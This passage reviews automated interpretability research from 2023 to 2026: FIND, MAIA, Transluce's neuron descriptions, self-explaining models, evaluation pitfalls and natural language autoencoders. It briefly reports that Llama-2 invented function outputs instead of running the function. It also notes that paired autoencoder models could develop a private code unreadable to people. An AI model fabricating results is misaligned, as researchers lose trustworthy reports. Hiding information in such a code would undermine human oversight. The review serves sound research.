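Most of the top-scoring neurons lie between layers 5 and 10. When Schwettmann and colleagues ablated the 6,400 neurons with the highest scores for an image, about 1.4% of the total, the probability of the caption's first noun fell by 80% on average. Ablating 6,400 random neurons from the same layers barely changed that probability. For one photograph, the caption changed from "a man surfing on a wave" to "a man in a kayak on a lake" after they ablated only 50 neurons, but didn't change when they ablated 6,400 random ones.

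A drop was predictable because the score ranks neurons by their estimated effect on this word, so the experiment mainly confirms that the estimate works. It doesn't prove that the neurons matter because of the words on their lists, although ablating only the readable neurons also changed the captions substantially. It also provides little evidence about individual neurons, because the largest effects came from removing thousands together.

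The study covers one unusual model. *Finding and Editing Multi-Modal Neurons in Pre-Trained Transformers* (2023) searched for multi-modal neurons in other models that combine an image encoder with a language model, and proposed a way to replace one word in a caption with another by editing neurons.

### Where images become language

Schwettmann and colleagues also tested whether the linear layer had already translated the image into words before GPT-J processed it. For each image vector, they found the five nearest words in GPT-J's input vocabulary. For one patch of a photograph of a snowboarder, these were "heels", "merits", "flames", "platform" and "fledged". Across 1,000 images, such words had an average CLIPScore of 19.17, compared with 19.22 for words found from random vectors. They concluded that the image vectors "do not encode interpretable semantics" and that the translation happens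 inside GPT-J.

Later work suggests that they compared the vectors with the wrong thing. The vectors in a model's input vocabulary represent words out of context, whereas its middle layers represent words as parts of sentences. In *LatentLens*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) ran almost three million short image descriptions through each language model, stored the vectors from several layers, and found those nearest to each image vector. GPT-5 then judged whether any of the five nearest words fitted the patch or the image. On average across 15 models and all the layers studied, 68% of image vectors had a fitting word, compared with 32% when Krojer and colleagues used the input vocabulary, as in the 2023 work. The result also held for an image encoder trained without text and for a purely linear connection.

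Even at the input, the image vectors most resembled text from the middle layers, often layers 8 to 16. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026) reports a similar match, and adds that about 40% of image vectors hardly depend on the image. The 2023 test therefore showed only that image vectors don't resemble single words, a narrower conclusion than Schwettmann and colleagues drew. Krojer and colleagues did not test BEIT with GPT-J, so that pairing could still be an exception. But their result would fit the position of the multimodal neurons, because if image vectors already resemble text from the middle layers, neurons in layers 5 to 10 may be among the first that can use them.

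Image vectors can resemble text vectors without working like them. *Line of Sight* (Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up that Andreas co-wrote, studied LLaVA-NeXT, a newer model that answers questions about images. The researchers calculated a direction from the average difference between images of two classes and added it to the model's image vectors, which changed the answers in predictable ways. When they pushed a picture of hay bales on a farm towards "pizza", the model described a picnic. Directions derived from the class names instead did no better than random ones. One possible reason is that Rajaram and colleagues took the class-name directions either from the model's output vocabulary or from text in the same layer, while Krojer and colleagues found that early image vectors were closer to text from later layers.

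The directions worked best in early layers. Setting all the image vectors to zero after layer 12 had almost no effect on the coherence of the answers, so Rajaram and colleagues conclude that the model has moved the image information to the text positions by then. Coherence is a weak test of this, because a well-formed answer can still describe the wrong picture. Rajaram and colleagues also had people compare neurons with sparse autoencoder features, which are directions found by a second network trained to rewrite activations as a few active components. The features were only slightly easier to interpret, so single neurons were still reasonable to describe, at least for images.

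### FIND: functions with known answers

Researchers can check a description of a neuron against human descriptions, activations or the effects of ablation, but they have no correct description to compare it with. FIND (function interpretation and description) avoids this problem by replacing neurons with 2,275 functions of four kinds, which Schwettmann and colleagues made themselves. The system under test can run a function on any input and see the output, but it cannot see the code. It must then explain what the function does.

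| Kind | Number | Simple example | Complications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numeric | 1,000 | x becomes ax + b | Noise, a faulty interval, two formulas combined |
| String | 1,000 | "apple" becomes "elppa" | Several operations in a row |
| Concept | 200 | High output for words about winter sports | Two concepts at once |
| Factual relation | 75 | A country becomes its capital | An exception, such as countries in Asia |

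The numeric and string functions are Python programs. Some numeric functions add random noise to every output. Others behave normally except in one interval, where they return random values around the function's mean. Others are small neural networks trained to imitate a formula.

The concept and relation functions imitate parts of a language model. Each passes its input, with an instruction, to Vicuna-13B, an open language model. For a concept such as plants and botany, the instruction is to answer 1 if the word is related to the concept and 0 if it isn't. The function outputs p₁/(p₀ + p₁), where p₁ and p₀ are the probabilities Vicuna gives to the answers 1 and 0. "Garden" should therefore score close to 1 and "car" close to 0.

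Schwettmann and colleagues score explanations in two ways. For numeric and string functions, the system must write code, which they run and compare with the original function. Numeric code passes if its squared error, relative to the size of the function's outputs, is below 0.1. For string, concept and relation functions, they test the description in words. A version of Vicuna trained for this task reads the description and three examples, then picks the example that comes from the function. It does this ten times per function, and random guessing would be right a third of the time. Given correct descriptions, it chose correctly in at least 95% of cases, and its scores for GPT-4's descriptions correlated at about 0.9 with those of human judges.

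### The first interpretability agent

A new kind of explainer, the automated interpretability agent, came with the test. It is a language model that chooses inputs, runs the function on them, looks at the results and repeats this until it writes an explanation. When given a function that responds to road transport, for example, the GPT-4 agent tried different vehicles to find out whether the function also responded to sea or air travel. GPT-4 took an average of 4.1 rounds per function. Llama-2, an open model from Meta, often invented the outputs instead of running the function.

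Schwettmann and colleagues compared the agent with a language model that received ten fixed inputs and their outputs but could not run experiments. In a third version, the agent started with the ten inputs and could then try its own. The table gives the scores for descriptions in words.

| Model | Concepts: agent | Concepts: examples | Concepts: both | Relations: agent | Relations: examples | Relations: both |
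|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.56 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.39 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Llama-2-70b | 0.34 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.46 |

According to the paper, even the best agent failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. Its score depends heavily on how it is judged. On the same string functions, GPT-4 scored 0.82 for its descriptions but 0.23 for its code, which had to reproduce the outputs exactly. On numeric functions, its code scored 0.33.

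### How an agent misses South America

A function might return the capital of any country except those in South America, for which it returns "undefined". An agent that tried Japan, France and Mexico would see only correct capitals, and might report that the function maps countries to capitals. South America has 12 of the world's roughly 195 countries, so even an agent that tested ten countries at random would miss the exception about half the time. To find it reliably, the agent would have to suspect that an exception exists and test one region after another. Schwettmann and colleagues report that the agents missed the exceptions in almost all cases, even though the prompt mentions that the rule may fail for some inputs.

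Only two of the ten tests use inputs from the exception, so a description that ignores South America can still score at least 0.8. It may well score higher. If the choices are "Peru, undefined" and two pairs that don't involve countries, the judge will probably pick Peru anyway. GPT-4 even scored slightly higher on relations with exceptions than on those without. Its 0.92 therefore shows that it can find the main rule, but is weak evidence that it would notice a hidden fault, which may be the only part that matters in an audit. Schwettmann and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest adding more tests from the exception.

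### Was the agent better than MILAN?

The paper labels the version with fixed examples "MILAN", but this version uses the same language models as the agent. It shares with the 2022 captioning system of that name only the practice of writing a description from examples chosen beforehand.

The choice of examples also gave it a large advantage. MILAN and OpenAI's procedure start from the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly. In FIND, people who knew the concept had written lists of related words, and each set of ten inputs contained two words from the right list and eight from others. An agent looking for "arachnids and arachnology" on its own tended to start with words like "apple", "dog" and "car", and might never try a word related to spiders. Having two words with high outputs among the ten examples removes much of the need to search.

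The jump from 0.56 to 0.89 on concepts thus measures how much relevant inputs help, not how well the 2022 method would have done. It also contradicts the paper's statement that agents outperform non-interactive methods. Gordon (2024) repeats that statement in *AI agents help explain other AI systems*, an article for MIT News. On concepts, the GPT-4 agent did much worse alone than the same model with fixed examples, and once it had those examples, its own experiments added nothing. On relations, the agent did slightly better alone than the model with fixed examples, and combining examples with experiments was clearly best. The results support giving an agent good examples first and then letting it add its own experiments.

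### Do the functions resemble parts of a network?

FIND includes complications that researchers have seen in real networks. Some neurons respond to two unrelated concepts, as 60 of the concept functions do, and gaps or biases in training data can make a model fail for one group of inputs. An agent that can't find a simple rule in a Python function is unlikely to explain a neuron any better.

It is harder to infer from a method's success on FIND that it will work on real neural networks. Every FIND function has a short, correct description because someone started with the description and built the function to match. A real neuron may have no such description, and the neurons that Bolukbasi and colleagues examined in BERT seemed to respond to different things in different data sets. In addition, most parts of a language model respond to words in context, while FIND's concept functions take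 isolated words.

Vicuna is itself a neural network, and its behaviour doesn't always match its instructions. On average, the concept functions gave 0.85 for related words and 0.08 for unrelated ones, but the function for "hiking" averaged only 0.38 on words that people had listed for hiking, and the one for "the relationship of an element to its class" averaged 0.71 on unrelated words. An agent that described these functions accurately could lose marks, because the answer key contains Vicuna's instructions and not its actual behaviour. Schwettmann and colleagues also note that Vicuna might associate men with mathematics more strongly than it does women. An agent that discovered this would get no credit.

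The FIND paper describes its benchmark as a test of "necessary, but not sufficient" abilities, and says the real test is whether explanations lead to useful findings about real models. The benchmark also treats every function as a black box, while most interpretability research examines the inside of a model.

Schwettmann told Gordon that agents might "surface behaviors that would otherwise be difficult for scientists to detect". She said that, unlike earlier models trained only to describe neurons, agents could offer "a general interface for explaining other systems". Tamar Rott Shaham, the paper's other lead author, said that the agents "often overlook finer-grained details", probably because they test too few inputs where a function behaves irregularly. The team hoped eventually to audit systems such as those for self-driving cars and face recognition before deployment. It was already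 building tools to let an agent experiment on real neural networks.

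## 2024 to 2026: agents, trained explainers and doubts about how to grade them

FIND's agent worked on functions that FIND's designers had made. Four of the eight FIND authors, including Schwettmann and Andreas but not Bau, then helped build MAIA, an agent for real networks. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) describes how MAIA takes its experimental method from the FIND agent and adds images.

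### MAIA experiments on vision models

MAIA consists of GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts images, and a set of tools that it uses by writing short Python programs. One tool finds the 15 ImageNet photographs that activate a neuron most strongly. Others generate a picture from a text prompt or edit a picture according to an instruction. For a neuron that seems to respond to bow ties, an investigation could run like this:

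1. MAIA retrieves the 15 photographs, with the active regions highlighted.
2. It writes down several hypotheses, such as "bow ties", "formal clothes" and "pets in clothes".
3. It generates pictures of a bow tie on a pet and on a child, to see whether the wearer matters.
4. It replaces the bow tie in a picture with a plain shirt and compares the activations before and after.
5. It revises its hypotheses and continues until it is confident enough to write a description and a short label.

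MILAN stops after the first step and generates a description from the results. The edit in step 4 tests whether the bow tie itself activates the neuron or merely tends to appear alongside something that does.

Rott Shaham and colleagues evaluated descriptions of 100 neurons in each of three networks. From each description, GPT-4 wrote prompts for pictures that should activate the neuron and for neutral pictures. The team pooled the prompts from all the methods, had GPT-4 pick the seven that best fitted each description, generated the pictures and measured the activations. Eight interpretability researchers used MAIA's tools to describe a quarter of the neurons. In a second test, crowd workers read a description and chose which of four sets of photographs activated the neuron.

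| Network | Activation: MILAN | Activation: CLIP-Dissect | Activation: MAIA | Activation: experts | Workers correct: MILAN | Workers correct: MAIA | Workers correct: experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 2.99 | 3.37 | 3.50 | 4.15 | 66% | 79% | 85% |
| CLIP | 2.79 | 3.36 | 3.41 | 3.29 | 57% | 65% | 70% |
| DINO | 1.03 | 0.44 | 1.93 | 1.97 | 48% | 67% | 81% |

MAIA did better than MILAN throughout. It clearly beat CLIP-Dissect, an older method that picks labels from a list of words, only on DINO. On the other two networks, CLIP-Dissect's neutral pictures also activated the neurons less than MAIA's did, so it separated the two kinds of picture about as well. The paper calls MAIA's descriptions comparable to those of experts. The activations support this for CLIP and DINO, but the crowd workers did better with the experts' descriptions on all three networks.

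The team also built 85 artificial neurons that respond to simple concepts such as stripes, so that, as in FIND, the correct descriptions were known. Human judges preferred MAIA's descriptions of them to MILAN's 73% of the time and to the experts' 53% of the time. An object detector supplies the artificial neurons' responses, so they can't imitate a neuron that responds to edges, or to the spoke pattern that flowers and bicycle wheels share.

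The best evidence that experiments help comes from a dog-breed classifier. In its training pictures, each breed tended to appear against one kind of background, such as snow or jungle, and in the test pictures the pairings were different. Rott Shaham and colleagues had MAIA experiment on the 50 most informative neurons in the last layer and keep those that respond to a breed whatever the background. MAIA kept 22, and a new classifier that used only these was right 83.7% of the time, compared with 73.1% for the original network. When GPT-4V only described the exemplar sets, without experiments, and the researchers kept the 23 neurons whose descriptions mentioned dogs, accuracy was 69.0%, no better than with randomly chosen neurons.

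In FIND, experiments didn't improve the model's results on concepts once it had good examples, but here the same model did much better when it could run experiments. The instructions may explain part of the gap, because the researchers told only MAIA to look for neurons that ignore the background.

MAIA sometimes made mistakes because its tools failed, for example when the image editor removed the wrong object. It also drew conclusions from too little evidence. In one run, it generated an underwater picture that activated the neuron more strongly than any of the photographs, then stopped and wrote a description that fitted only that picture. Rott Shaham and colleagues conclude that MAIA still needs human supervision.

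Atkinson and Feucht also object that predicting activations is not enough. They favour a test that replaces a neuron's real activations with those the description predicts and measures how much the network's output changes. OpenAI's team had proposed this test in 2023 but mostly avoided it because of its cost.

*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) bases its tools on MAIA's, and *AnyBottle* (2026) uses a MAIA agent to label visual concepts, telling it to conclude after 25 rounds.

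### Transluce describes every neuron in a language model

An agent that runs many experiments per neuron takes too much compute to use on a whole language model. Schwettmann's institute, Transluce, went back to describing exemplar sets and tried to do it more accurately and with less compute. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) describe all 458,752 neurons of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Schwettmann is a co-author, and the acknowledgements thank Andreas for comments. The method builds on OpenAI's simulation procedure, and the paper cites MILAN as earlier work.

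Neurons in this model can have negative as well as positive activations, so Choi and colleagues described each neuron twice. One neuron, for example, is strongly negative on places in the Pacific Northwest and strongly positive on words such as "eastern". The procedure has four steps:

1. Collect the text excerpts with the most extreme activations.
2. Show 10 to 20 of them to an explainer, a version of GPT-4o-mini trained for the task, with the most active words marked. Have it write 25 candidate descriptions.
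3. Score each candidate by simulation on 25 new excerpts, 20 with extreme activations and five chosen at random. The simulator is a version of Llama trained for this task.
4. Keep the candidate with the highest score.

Candidate descriptions of the same neuron can get very different scores. For neuron 8883 in layer 31, "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation" scored 0.01, while a list of word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB" scored 0.86. MILAN needed a penalty in its formula to avoid generic descriptions. Here the random excerpts have a similar effect, because a vague description predicts activity in excerpts where the neuron is inactive.

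On 100 neurons, the chosen descriptions averaged 0.61, compared with 0.55 for a human expert's. The expert, one of the authors, could see the scores and revise, but tried only about three descriptions per neuron, while the explainer tried 25. The simulator had also been trained on machine-written descriptions. With a larger Llama model that had no such training, the automatic descriptions still scored higher, at 0.38 compared with 0.34, but both scores were lower than before, so the size of a score depends on the simulator.

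The database cost about $21,000, or less than five cents per neuron. It has the weakness Huang and colleagues found in OpenAI's scores, since most of the test excerpts activate the neuron strongly. Choi and colleagues say that some behaviour they wanted to understand depended on weaker activations, which the descriptions may not cover.

### A model learns to describe its own features

Li, Guo and colleagues removed the exemplar set from the explainer's input in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2026, first posted in November 2025). Andreas is a co-author, several other co-authors work at Transluce, and the paper reuses Transluce's method for training a simulator.

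Li and colleagues replaced one of the word vectors in a language model's input with the direction of a sparse autoencoder feature and asked the model what activates the feature. They trained the model to answer with the feature's label from Neuronpedia, a public database. The model being explained was Llama-3.1-8B, and they trained both copies of it and several other models as explainers.

They tested the explainers on 1,550 features left out of training. GPT-4.1-mini scored how closely each description matched the feature's Neuronpedia label. Complete activation vectors have no labels, so a simulator measured how well the descriptions predicted similarity to the vector in new text. The table gives both scores out of 100.

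| Explainer of Llama-3.1-8B | Match with label | Prediction for complete activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Copying the nearest known label | 58.5 | 38.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B without training | 40.1 | 43.3 |

The model scored 76.2, compared with 58.5 for copying the nearest known label, which indicates that it learned more than a lookup table. Llama reached 71% of its final score with only 0.8% of the training features, while Qwen reached 35% of its own with the same share.

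Li and colleagues' main hypothesis, which they call privileged access, is that a model can learn to explain itself better than another model can learn to explain it. The comparison with Qwen and the larger Llama supports this, but the Instruct version matched the labels just as well as the model itself, so an explainer may only need activations similar to those of the model it explains. Qwen and the larger Llama also needed an extra layer to convert the vectors to their own format, and giving the larger Llama a better starting point for that layer raised its score from 63.9 to 74.1.

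Another experiment avoids this problem because the explainer receives only text. Li and colleagues added a hint, such as "Hint: B", to multiple-choice questions and trained models to predict how Qwen's answer would change if the hint were removed. Qwen was exactly right about itself 83.4% of the time, and Llama was right about Qwen 58.1% of the time. This is better evidence that models have an advantage in predicting their own behavior, although Qwen may be working out what it would answer without the hint, which wouldn't require any information about its internal workings.

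The correct answers in the hint experiment are also measured. For features, however, the "correct" labels come from an automatic procedure like those of Bills and colleagues at OpenAI. When the researchers checked 100 answers that the judge had scored zero, they blamed poor labels for about 44% and the explainer for about 27%. One feature responded to phrases like "rather than", which the explainer correctly described as comparisons or contrasts, while the label referred to computational terms. The researchers did not check high-scoring answers in the same way, though the explainer could have received full marks there for reproducing a wrong label.

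### Published answers make an unreliable key

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) tests whether human explanations are a safer standard than automatic labels. It uses circuits, groups of components that together perform a task in a language model. The paper's agent forms and tests hypotheses, as MAIA does, and Andreas, Torralba and Rott Shaham are co-authors.

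Haklay and colleagues collected six published analyses of which components a language model uses for a task and what those components do. They gave an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 the list of components, but not the explanations. Most of the components were attention heads, which copy information from one position in a text to another. One analysis covers how GPT-2 completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", including which heads it uses and what each group of heads does.

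The agent could check which words a head reads from, translate intermediate activations into words, and replace a component's output with its output on another text. It used these tools about 14 times per component. In a simpler version, the same Claude model received a fixed set of results and wrote its explanation in one pass. GPT-5 matched the explanations from both versions with the published ones. Both came fairly close to the published analyses, and the agent did no better overall.

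This comparison doesn't account for how each system reached its answer. The agent tested whether its explanations held for new sentences, for example by replacing the people with companies. Haklay and colleagues consider this testing an important advantage, but it doesn't improve the agent's result if the final explanation is the same.

The published answers could also be wrong or incomplete. Earlier researchers had labelled one head in the model Pythia-160M a "previous-token head", one that reads from the word or word fragment just before. When Haklay and colleagues tested it on 150 ordinary texts, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. An agent that did not use this label would lose marks for a defensible answer.

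Claude could also give some of the answers from memory. Asked about the circuit for the "Mary and John" task without any experiments, it listed individual heads by number and explained their roles. To test how much it relied on memory, Haklay and colleagues mixed the experimental results with scrambled ones. Accuracy changed little until the scrambled share exceeded about 70%, then dropped sharply. The sharp drop means memory alone can't explain the scores, but the steady accuracy with moderate noise could come from memory or from patterns still visible in the results.

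They propose a test that needs no published explanation. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly change the model's output. One set of a head's weights, KQ, determines which positions it reads from, and another, OV, determines what it copies. Haklay and colleagues exchange each set separately and define the distance between heads h₁ and h₂ as

dist(h₁, h₂) = ½(√JSD_KQ + √JSD_OV),

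where JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how much the model's probabilities for the next word have changed. A good grouping puts heads close to others in their own group and far from those in other groups. The silhouette score expresses this on a scale from −1 to 1.

Random groupings scored between −0.28 and −0.18 on the five tasks tested, and the published groupings between 0.02 and 0.21. The agent's groupings averaged between −0.13 and 0.07, above random but mostly below the published ones. The explanations still need a separate check, because the test measures only how the heads are grouped, and correct groups would get the same score even if their descriptions were entirely wrong.

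### Turning activations into text and back

Natural language autoencoders, developed at Anthropic, use neither labels nor published answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues introduced them in May 2026. Two team members, Dan Mossing and Jeff Wu, had worked on OpenAI's 2023 project to explain neurons with GPT-4. The paper shares no authors with the four papers of 2021 to 2023, but it cites later Transluce research on models that answer questions about activations.

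The system consists of two copies of the language model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation vector h and writes a few paragraphs of text z. The second, the reconstructor, estimates h from z alone. Training rewards the pair for keeping the squared error ‖h − AR(z)‖² small, where AR(z) is the reconstructor's output. The reconstructor can estimate h well only if the text carries information about it.

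This formula doesn't require the text to be true or even readable, so the two models could in principle develop a private code. To prevent this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained them on summaries of the text that had produced each activation, then penalized them if their writing drifted too far. The reconstructions explained 30% to 40% of the variance in the activations after training on the summaries alone, and 60% to 80% after full training.

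The researchers tested one explanation by editing it. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", and the verbalizer's text for the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", then used the reconstructor to turn both versions into vectors. They added the difference between the vectors to the model's activation. About half the time, the couplet then ended in "mouse" or "house" instead of "rabbit". The explanation therefore reflected something that influences the model's choice of rhyme.

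The verbalizer also invents details. Given a passage about a dynasty, it might name a king the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend trusting general themes and claims that recur over several neighbouring words. Reading the explanations this way helped them find out why an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The explanations suggested that the model represented the user as a Russian speaker, and a search of the training data then found translated questions paired with untranslated answers.

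Three members of that team also worked on a less favourable test, *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, August 2026). The paper introduces CHIVE, a system that finds unexpected behaviour in a language model and investigates it by editing the prompt. In one case, a model made a coding error, apparently because of misleading parameter names. CHIVE renamed the parameters, sampled 30 new answers and measured whether the error became less frequent. No one on the CHIVE team worked on the four papers of 2021 to 2023.

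These measurements provide an answer key that does not depend on human or automatic explanations. Karvonen and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 the original conversation and a proposed edit, and asked for the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. In some versions of the test, it could also use a natural language autoencoder, a sparse autoencoder or an activation oracle (a model trained to answer questions about activations). None of the three tools made its predictions better than they were from the conversation alone. This held for two target models and three families of predictor.

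The tools did produce relevant information. In the coding case, the autoencoder's text correctly described the misunderstanding, which helped the predictor. But other cases offset these successes, because the output missed what mattered or misled the predictor. The texts usually mentioned both the suspected cause and the behaviour, but almost never described one as causing the other.

The two studies measure different uses. The Russian answers were unexplained, and the autoencoder suggested where to look for a cause. In CHIVE's test, the predictor already has a possible cause from the proposed edit, so it needs evidence for or against that cause rather than a new idea. Karvonen and colleagues note that most of their cases are simpler than those in safety audits. They still advise treating causal claims based on these tools as suggestive only, and checking them by experiment where possible.

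### Are neurons the right thing to describe?

Researchers also disagree about which parts of a network to describe. Anthropic (2023) argued that neurons are a poor choice because many respond to unrelated things. One neuron in a vision model, for example, responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Sparse autoencoders are meant to separate such mixtures into features that are easier to name. Li and colleagues used such features as training material.

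Choi and colleagues continued to work with neurons, and found the descriptions useful without the added computation of training a sparse autoencoder. They also saw a possible benefit in neurons that respond to a mixture of unrelated things. Some of Llama's neurons for the Bible were also active on unrelated text, and a mixture of this kind might be the source of a model's mistake.
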